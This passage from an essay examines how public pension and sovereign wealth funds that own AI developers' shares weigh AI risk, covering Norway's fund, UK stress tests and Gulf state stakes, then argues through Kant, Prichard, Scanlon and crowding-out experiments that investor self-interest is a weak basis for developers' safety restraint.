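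Other public funds profited from the listing. *Anthropic’s record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that the Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies public pensions, found at least 18 American public pension funds with a stake in Anthropic through private funds. These pension funds include CalPERS, the largest pension fund for California's public employees, and the fund for Los Angeles's police and firefighters.

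In May 2026 the head of CalPERS had joined Levine and New York State's comptroller in a letter to SpaceX, objecting to reported plans that would make it the most management-friendly company ever to list in America at that scale (NYC Comptroller, 2026). Together they represented more than $1 trillion in assets, but SpaceX listed in June under Elon Musk's control. Press reports of the October letter to Anthropic name only Levine. Public funds may find it easier to agree on shareholders' rights, which help any investor, than on the pace of AI, which affects the value of what they own.

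### Norway and the price of AI shares

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad. It was worth about 22 trillion kroner, more than $2 trillion, at the end of September 2026. The fund owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it is the closest real investor to the owner of the whole market in the earlier examples. It has no pension payments coming due, and the government can spend up to 3% of it a year, which is its expected annual return. If Norway discounted the future at the same 3%, a dollar of damage in 2100 would count as 11 cents today. At 7%, which Tallarita thinks is closer to the stock market's rate, it would count as less than one cent.

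The fund, which is run by the central bank's investment arm, has published a position on responsible AI since 2023. It asks boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, to be able to explain their systems, and to manage the risks, including risks to society. The fund has also supported government regulation. In 2024 it backed a resolution asking Apple to report on its use of AI, and in 2025 it backed one at Microsoft on the risks of doing business in countries with serious human rights problems. Neither resolution would have slowed any developer, but the fund came close to following Gordon's advice to index funds by announcing its principles and then supporting other shareholders' requests for information.

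Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, sounded more alarmed in a speech on 11 August 2026, when he said that the fund could disappear and that this was "not totally improbable". The Straits Times' *Norway wealth fund manager says fund collapse not impossible* reports that he said a burst AI bubble combined with a trade war between the United States and China could destroy at least 80% of the value of the fund's shares. Shares make up about 72% of the fund, so an 80% fall would cut its total value by about 58% even if its bonds and property kept their value.

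Tangen also mentioned nuclear war and biological terrorism. AI might help terrorists make a pathogen, but he did not link AI to bioterrorism in the speech as reported. His AI scenario is a fall in share prices, not harm done by AI systems.

The central bank had studied that possibility in more detail. In 2025 it modelled a scenario in which AI disappoints and the fund loses 35% of its value, according to Observer. This was a stress test, not a forecast. A 35% loss today would be about 7.7 trillion kroner, or 1.4 million kroner for each Norwegian. In the earlier example of an AI-made pathogen that killed 20 million people, world share values fell by 2%, which would reduce the fund's value by about 1.4%. Judged only by its effect on the portfolio, disappointment with AI is about 24 times as bad as the pandemic. A manager who ranks dangers this way will worry about share prices first, even if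 the fund invests for the long term.

Technology companies made up about 32% of the fund's shares in mid-2026, up from 20% five years earlier. In February, the finance ministry had asked the central bank about this concentration and about geopolitical risk. The bank's reply, a letter of 1 September titled *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2026), stresses the importance of broad diversification. Observer reports that the bank advised against capping the fund's holdings in individual companies or sectors. It expected caps to reduce returns and to miss much of the exposure to AI, because companies outside the technology sector also depend on it. The bank also warned that the fund is too large to sell its holdings quickly in a crisis.

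Caps would also do little about dangerous AI, since selling shares rarely changes what a company does, as Broccardo and colleagues argued. If the fund keeps its shares, it remains a universal owner that can vote at every listed developer and would lose money if one of them damaged the others. The bank did not give this as a reason. Trond Grande, the deputy chief executive, called the concentration "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken".

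### The British regulator's stress tests

The UK Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace pension schemes, took a similar approach in October 2026. It asked trustees to test how much their schemes depend on AI across the whole portfolio, instead of counting technology shares. According to Arab48, it warned that the same risk may be hidden in infrastructure, energy, property and lending. A scheme might own a power company, a warehouse fund and some corporate bonds that all rely on demand from data centres.

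The regulator said these assets could fall together if businesses adopt AI more slowly than investors expect, companies build more capacity than customers need, or governments tighten regulation. Trustees should question their advisers and estimate how much they could lose, how easily they could raise cash, and whether assets that usually move separately would fall together. They need not sell anything, since the regulator asked only for a response in proportion to the risk.

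All three scenarios concern the price of AI-related assets, and the regulator counted one possible remedy for dangerous AI as a risk. A safety law that cut the value of AI-dependent shares by 10% would cost an S&P 500 fund 4.4% of its value, as calculated earlier, whereas the cyberattack in the earlier example cost the world share market only 0.13%. A trustee who ran both scenarios would conclude that the safety law was more than thirty times as harmful to the scheme as the attack.

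The regulator's method could still help investors who worry about harm. Trustees have to trace connections between companies that seem unrelated, and doing so would also show them which holdings would fail if AI agents disabled a payment network. Adding such a scenario would take little extra work once the connections were known, though it would still leave out deaths.

### State funds that bought into developers

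Norway's finance ministry has refused to let the country's sovereign wealth fund buy shares in private companies unless they are about to list. Until Anthropic prepared to list, the fund could therefore own OpenAI or Anthropic only indirectly, through shareholders such as Microsoft and Amazon. Funds in Singapore and the Gulf had no such rule and bought stakes directly.

| State investor | Owner | Developers bought into, with year of first reported purchase |
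|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic (2025) |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic (2026) |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI (2024), xAI (2024), Anthropic (2026) |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | xAI (2024), Anthropic (2025) |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia, through its Public Investment Fund | xAI (2026) |

Funds that invested in xAI received SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought the company in 2026. They may have sold some of those shares since, and an American prospectus has to name only shareholders with more than 5%, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the funds own now.

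Other investors' gains allow a rough estimate of what two of the stakes might be worth. The hedge fund Coatue invested $4.75 billion in Anthropic starting in 2025, and its stake was worth more than $16 billion after the listing, according to the L.A. Times. If GIC bought at similar prices and kept its shares, the $4.5 billion it invested would now be worth about $15 billion, or roughly 1.2% of the company. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the same sale, the Los Angeles firm Manhattan West paid $31 million for shares that Forbes estimates are now worth over $1 billion. With the same return, Mubadala's shares would be worth about $16 billion if it had kept them all.

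A fund with a direct stake in an AI developer has less reason for caution than an investor who holds the whole market. Outside estimates put GIC's total assets at about $900 billion. Suppose half of that is in shares, equal to 0.3% of the world share market, and that GIC owns 1.2% of the developer in the earlier example. GIC gains $1.2 billion when the developer skips its safety measure and loses about $100 billion in a disaster. Its break-even probability of disaster is about 1.2%, nearly four times that of an investor who owns every company in proportion but well below the founder's 9%. For a fund like GIC, whose task is to preserve Singapore's reserves over the long term, the hope of a high return is enough to explain the purchase.

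National strategy is easier to see in the Gulf. Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. MGX was a founding investor in Stargate, the data-centre venture OpenAI announced in January 2025, and G42 is building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI will use. An agreement with Washington in May 2025 opened the way for the Emirates to import large numbers of advanced American chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain owns shares in xAI's parent company and is building data centres with xAI. These governments want computing power, jobs and good relations with Washington, which a portfolio's returns don't measure.

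Like Amazon and Nvidia, a state that supplies computing power can gain more from competition between AI developers than it loses as a shareholder. The Gulf states also sell oil and gas that could help power data centres elsewhere.

Still, national strategy and diversification can be compatible, because most of a Gulf state's wealth is oil and gas in the ground. Buying AI shares diversifies the country even if it concentrates the fund. Norway also needed to diversify away from oil and gas, and did so by buying shares in listed companies around the world. MGX has invested in three competing developers, which looks more like a bet on the whole industry than an alliance with one company. A universal owner with stakes in all three might want them to race less, because a disaster would also hurt the hospitals, shops and banks it owns. Such companies make up a much smaller share of MGX's portfolio.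 Neither the Gulf funds nor Singapore's have publicly asked a developer to slow down.

### Limits on what the funds can do

A fund's stake would be too small to restrain a developer. If the three officials who wrote to SpaceX had half of their $1 trillion in shares spread across the world, they would own about 0.3% of each company. Norway's 1.5% is the largest stake of its kind, and the ministry does not let the fund hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. Grande told Observer that the main constraint on the fund's managers is the mandate, which sets a benchmark and limits how far they may depart from it.

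Funds that invest in private companies have even less influence. Listed companies at least have to hold shareholder votes, but a pension fund usually invests in private companies as a limited partner in a private equity or venture fund, so it puts in money and leaves the decisions to the firm that runs the fund. Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a small police pension fund in Illinois who also runs a consulting firm, writes in Institutional Investor that limited partners learn only what the manager chooses to tell them. He thinks that few pension funds ask about the safety of frontier AI, although they would never buy a bond without checking the borrower's accounts.

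Calvello wants funds to treat AI safety as part of due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money. A fund could ask whether anyone outside a company can verify its safety controls and how quickly investors would learn that one had failed. It could also ask who has the authority to stop a model's release, and whether that person has ever used it. Trustees can ask these questions without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, and the questions suit funds whose duty is to protect members' money. But they may not change what developers do. An investor who makes demands when a popular developer is raising money can lose its place to one who makes none, and Anthropic easily found buyers in November.

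Developers have also tried to limit state investors' influence. In a July 2025 message to staff, obtained by Wired, Amodei accepted that taking money from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators. He argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier, and hoped to take it without giving the investors any influence. The American government also discourages foreign state funds from seeking influence, because it reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. A fund that seeks a board seat or confidential technical information at an AI developer is much more likely to face a review than one that stays passive. Rules meant to keep AI secrets from foreign governments therefore also make it harder for their funds to check a developer's safety.

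Norway's fund has reasons to avoid a conflict with American technology companies. In its September letter, the central bank cited an expert council's warning that, in the most extreme case, other governments could raise taxes on the fund or confiscate its assets. The State Department had complained in 2025 after the fund sold its Caterpillar shares because of Israel's use of the company's bulldozers. That November, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, because ministers feared they might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

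Levine was free to write to Amodei because he held political office, but his successor could as easily decide that New York should welcome AI companies. The trustees of each city pension fund must also approve any change in how that fund invests. Governments that own sovereign funds have other ways to influence developers. The Emirates, for example, could attach safety conditions to the computing power that OpenAI will use in Abu Dhabi. So far, though, the Gulf states have competed to attract AI companies, and strict conditions might lead those companies to build their data centres in a neighbouring country.

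## Whether investors' self-interest is the right reason for restraint

Universal owners such as New York City's pension funds could lose a lot of money if AI damaged the wider economy. Even if this gives them an interest in restraint, despite what they might gain from faster automation, it may be the wrong reason for a developer to hold back, because gambling with millions of lives seems to be a worse wrong than lowering the value of index funds.

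If a developer's duty to be careful comes from its investors' interests, the duty ends when those interests change, and the investors can waive it.

### Kant's shopkeeper

The philosopher Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. Duty requires this, but the shopkeeper may do it only to protect his trade. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, a teaching page, explains that for Kant an act done for that reason does not express a good will. The philosopher Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper who gives correct change because he wants more customers with one who would rather cheat but refuses solely because cheating is forbidden. Kant finds moral worth only in the second shopkeeper's honesty.

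A developer that holds back because its investors would otherwise lose money resembles Kant's shopkeeper who gives the right change because cheating would hurt his business. A shopkeeper acting from duty would give the same change, and the developer's restraint likewise keeps people equally safe whatever its motive. Restraint from self-interest lacks moral worth, which counts against the developer's character but gives nobody a reason to oppose the restraint.

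Kant has a more serious complaint. In the translation that Lumen Learning publishes, he warns that when conduct matches the moral law but isn't done for its sake, the match is "very contingent". The shopkeeper in *Primary texts for Kantian ethics* charges children the same price as everyone else because he would lose customers in a buyers' market if he didn't. If he had the only shop in town, he would no longer have this reason to be honest, but the children would still deserve a fair price.

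Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer must not expose people to grave danger without a good enough justification, even when doing so would pay its investors.
2. Investors have a financial interest in restraint only while restraint pays them.
3. The duty can therefore exist when the financial interest does not, so it must rest on something else.

The earlier calculations support the second premise. When faster automation raised all share values by 2%, the whole-market break-even probability of disaster rose from 0.33% to 9.4%, although the danger to everyone else did not change. Someone who rejected the first premise would have to say that a company may endanger people if the profit is large enough, and even Friedman expected executives to respect ethical custom.

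### Prichard and the demand for a proof

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard argued against basing duty on self-interest. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he imagines someone who has always tried to do what he ought, and who begins to wonder whether he would be justified in just having a good time. Like Glaucon in Plato's *Republic*, this person wants a proof that he should do his duty. One traditional proof is that doing right will make him happier. Prichard answers that this might make him want to do right, but would not show that he ought to.

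Suppose an executive asks why her company should not race, and an adviser shows her that racing would cost her shareholders more through their other investments than they would gain from the company. She learns that her shareholders would prefer restraint, but not whether racing would wrong the people it endangers, which may be what she was asking.

Prichard concludes, in a passage reproduced in WJEC's *Intuitionism*, that it is illegitimate to demand proof of a duty because people can only grasp a duty directly. He also holds that the right act does not depend on what is good (Prichard 2002, a posthumous reprint of the article). Many philosophers would reject the second claim. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, thinks a developer should avoid disasters because disasters are bad. But a utilitarian can agree with Prichard that the developer's own profit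 does not create the duty, so the objection to self-interest does not depend on the rest of his theory. Hurka (2014), in *Underivative Duty*, says that other philosophers of Prichard's period shared his most important views, though Prichard often stated them most forcefully.

Moral intuition is less useful when a board has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Almost everyone can see that a company may not kill bystanders for profit, but most people would have to think about whether it may add a one-in-100,000 chance of killing them to bring a cancer drug to patients a year earlier. A rule against imposing any risk would also ban cars. Directors who accept a duty to the public therefore still need estimates of the danger and the benefits, just as investors do, and nobody yet has reliable ones.

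### Whom the developer would wrong

Suppose a factory poisons a river and a child downstream dies. The factory's diversified shareholders lose money too, because they also own the insurance company that pays the child's medical bills. They may have a complaint against the factory's managers, but the child is the victim.

In the universal-owner argument, the owners are the victims. Its critics can reason that a company that breaks a duty not to endanger people wrongs the people it endangers, and that most people whom an AI disaster would harm own few shares or none. Even shareholders would suffer mainly because they might die or lose someone, rather than because their portfolios would lose value. A duty to protect portfolios is therefore different from the duty a reckless developer would break.

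The two duties have different consequences if investors are compensated for the risk. In the original example, skipping the safety measure carried a 1% risk of disaster, which cost an investor with 1% of the market an expected $2 billion. A government that wanted faster AI could pay $2 billion to the holders of each 1% of the market. Those investors would then have no financial reason to object, but everyone else would be in as much danger as before. Investors' right to risk their own savings does not entitle them to accept risks to other people's lives.

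Children are the clearest example of people whom investors' self-interest leaves out. Few own shares, but they have more years to lose than anyone else. Parents may vote their shares with their children in mind, but then their reason for restraint is love rather than the value of a portfolio. People not yet born cannot own shares, and today's investors discount the distant future heavily. Philosophers disagree about whether causing human extinction would wrong people who would otherwise have been born, since those people would never exist. It is easier to argue that a developer can wrong people who will be born into a world that its product has damaged.

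Defenders can point out that investors have some reason to protect people who own nothing, because companies need healthy workers and customers. But this self-interest protects people only in proportion to what they spend and produce, which is why the value placed on victims' lives made no difference to investors in the pandemic example.

### Votes in proportion to wealth

In the shareholder votes that Hart and Zingales recommend, shareholders would usually have votes in proportion to their shares. If households voted their own shares and all held the same companies, an average household in America's richest 1%, with $21 million in shares, would have more than 2,000 times as many votes as an average household in the poorer half, with $9,000.

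Counting votes by wealth can be fair for ordinary business decisions. Investors who put in the most money lose the most if the board chooses badly, and they supplied the money on those terms. But a person with $9,000 in shares has as much life to lose as a person with $21 million. If racing raises share prices, the richer person also gains far more, so such voting gives the most influence to the people with the most to gain from taking the risk.

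Rich shareholders who care about others may still vote to protect people without shares, but those people would then depend on the shareholders' generosity.

Elections also exclude people affected by the result, since children cannot vote and an American election on AI safety would leave out most of the world's population, but every citizen who votes has one ballot. How much shareholders' unequal votes matter depends on what they use them for. If the law requires safety tests and shareholders vote for stricter ones, people without shares become safer. But if shareholders vote to skip precautions that the law does not require, or if legislators leave the matter to them, people without shares bear the danger without a say.

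### Replies on behalf of investors

The philosopher Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, asks why tactical bombing seems morally different from a terrorist campaign that kills as many civilians. He thinks one natural answer, that the attackers have different aims, is usually mistaken. According to Grover's review of the book, he argues that whether an act is permissible rarely depends on the agent's reasons. Those reasons do affect the act's meaning, which matters in deciding whether to blame the agent.

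Under this distinction, a developer that holds back only to please index funds still acts permissibly. People can judge from its motive how much credit it deserves and what it might do if the funds change their minds. In an exchange with Dancy, Scanlon separates using a principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to judge how someone decided. Directors deciding whether to release a model should consider the danger and the benefits, not their own motives.

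Scanlon's view helps campaigners who use the financial argument, but it doesn't make investors' losses the reason recklessness is wrong. In the cases he discusses, a killing is impermissible because its benefits do not justify an exception to the prohibition on killing. He leaves open whether intention sometimes matters.

Campaigners can also say that one act may have several good reasons. A driver might slow down near a school to protect the children, avoid a fine and keep insurance costs down. If the police stopped issuing fines, the driver would still have the other two reasons. Likewise, the contingency of investors' returns as a reason for restraint is a problem only for a board that has no other reason.

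Financial arguments may also sway people who cannot act on moral ones. An American pension manager who accepted every moral objection in this section still could not sacrifice members' returns to protect strangers, but might lawfully vote for restraint that protected the whole portfolio. A trustee who does so also differs from Kant's shopkeeper, who protects his own income, because the trustee protects members' pensions out of a duty of loyalty. Critics can still say that this duty differs from the one the developer owes to the public.

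Hart and Zingales can also reply that their argument does not depend on self-interest alone. A shareholder who accepts a lower return to spare strangers from pollution is concerned about the right people. But in their model this concern is a preference, measured by the weight λ, and a company should respect it because its shareholders happen to have it. If most shareholders had a λ of zero, the model would give the company no reason to protect outsiders. Kant raised a similar problem about a person who helps others because he enjoys it, since he might stop when the feeling faded.

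Hart and Zingales could answer that they are explaining whose wishes executives should follow, not everything that morality requires. Shareholders may have a duty to care about strangers even if the model treats that concern as a preference. If so, a shareholder vote shows what the owners are willing to do but cannot make a reckless decision right.

### When financial reasons weaken moral ones

Having three reasons makes the driver near the school safer only if none of them weakens the others. Economists use the term "separability" for the assumption that incentives leave moral motives unchanged. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) reviewed 41 experiments and found that this assumption commonly fails. Money strengthened people's ethical motives in a few cases, but in most it weakened them, an effect called crowding out.

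In the best-known example, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents arrived late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, they introduced a fine at six of the centres, chosen at random. It was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16 while the fine was in force, and averaged almost 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell slightly.

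Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data cannot rule out either. Parents may have feared a worse penalty, such as losing the child's place, until the fine showed them nothing worse would happen. Or they may have thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine made it look like a service they could buy. Only the second explanation involves a moral motive.

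The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. According to a post on Econlib, he found that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres with some changes Rubinstein had suggested. Late arrivals again rose after the fine began and did not fall when it ended. The rise was larger among families who had often been late before the fine.

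The original researchers ran this repeat themselves, so it was not an independent test. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the result in an online survey that described the day-care situation. Respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they went back to their earlier answers once it was removed. The survey measured how people predicted they would behave, which may differ from what they would actually do. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the Haifa result holds generally.

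Other evidence is mixed too. Gneezy and Rustichini also paid people to answer intelligence-test questions, and those who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered no payment per answer. *What Motivates Effort?*, a larger experiment with 18 treatments, found that very low pay did not reduce effort. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students who received small payments for collecting charitable donations collected less than unpaid students. Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, studied a similar effect among donors, and another team successfully replicated the study in 2024.

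The strongest evidence against a general rule that incentives crowd out other motives comes from conservation. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and people did not conserve less after the payments stopped than they would have without them. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reports that early studies often found crowding out, while later work shows that incentives often succeed.

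The effect of an incentive seems to depend on how people receive it. Bowles describes an experiment with villagers in Colombia who depend on forests. Each villager decided how much to take from a shared resource, and everyone did better if all of them held back. Groups that could talk but could not make binding promises took less than before. Other groups faced a limit with fines too small to make obeying it the most profitable choice. They obeyed at first, but by the last three rounds they were acting almost entirely in their own interest.

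Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives can also strengthen moral motives, though less often than they weaken them. In some games, players spend their own money to fine others who do not contribute to the group, and cooperation grows. A fine from people who have made sacrifices themselves may look more like disapproval than a price.

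None of these experiments tested company boards, and telling directors that racing harms investors is different from fining them. The closest mechanism is what Bowles calls framing, in which an incentive suggests to people what kind of decision they are making. If a board adopted 0.33% as the acceptable chance of disaster, its members might come to think the company was entitled to take any smaller risk. They might also be slow to recover their scruples if investors later favoured speed, as the Haifa parents were slow to become punctual again. This is an analogy, but a survey of directors could test it by giving some a financial argument, some a moral one and some both.

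If framing does have this effect, shareholders could reduce it by describing the danger to people before the financial case. But American pension plans have a legal reason to do the opposite. Since the American Airlines ruling, their lawyers would probably want any mention of strangers' lives removed from the explanation of a vote.

### Two decisions for a board

Suppose a developer can gain $100 billion by skipping a safety measure, which adds a 1% chance of a disaster. As in the earlier example, the disaster would do $180 trillion of harm and destroy a fifth of the value of the world's shares. Suppose it would also kill 8 million people, and that the $180 trillion includes the harm of those deaths. In the first version of this decision, only the developer gains from skipping the measure. In the second, skipping it also speeds up automation and raises all share values by 2%, entirely at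 the expense of wages.

| Basis for the decision | Only the developer gains | All shareholders gain, at workers' expense |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own expected value | Skip the measure | Skip the measure |
| Diversified shareholders' financial returns | Keep it | Skip it |
| Shareholders' welfare, including concern for others | Keep it | Keep it if enough votes belong to people with sufficient concern for others |
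| A duty to the people in danger | Keep it | Keep it |

In the first decision, diversified investors expect to lose money if the company skips the measure, so they and the public both want the company to take it. Directors who care about the public can use the financial argument without compromising their beliefs. They may need it, because the company's own expected value is higher if it skips the measure. A board that decided on that value alone would be ignoring its diversified shareholders as well as the public.

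In the second decision, diversified investors expect to gain from skipping the measure, so a universal owner who counted only money would tell the directors to skip it. But the expected death toll is 80,000 (1% of 8 million). Directors who recognised a duty to the people in danger would refuse, because those people would bear the risk so that shareholders could take a larger part of workers' pay.

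Maximizing shareholder welfare could favor either keeping or skipping the measure. An investor with $500,000 in shares would gain about $9,200 on average if the developer skipped it. Her own added risk of dying would be one in 100,000, which she would value at $100 if she valued her life at $10 million, so that risk would not change her vote. She would vote to keep the measure if her λ was above about five billionths under the 2022 formula, or about 62% under the 2017 formula. The directors would have to find out what their shareholders thought, but the duty to the people in danger would be the same whatever they learned.

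A duty to the public doesn't always favour caution. Suppose skipping the measure would also bring forward a medicine that saved 200,000 lives. Someone who only counted lives would now skip the measure, because doing so would save more people than the 80,000 it would be expected to kill. Someone who thought killing people was worse than failing to save them might still refuse. The directors would have to settle this moral disagreement, and adding up portfolio gains and losses would not help them.

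Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who kept the measure in the second decision would be safest in court if they recorded a long-term benefit to the company as their reason. If the minutes of the first decision listed only losses to diversified shareholders, a new board making the second decision could conclude that the reason for the measure no longer applied.
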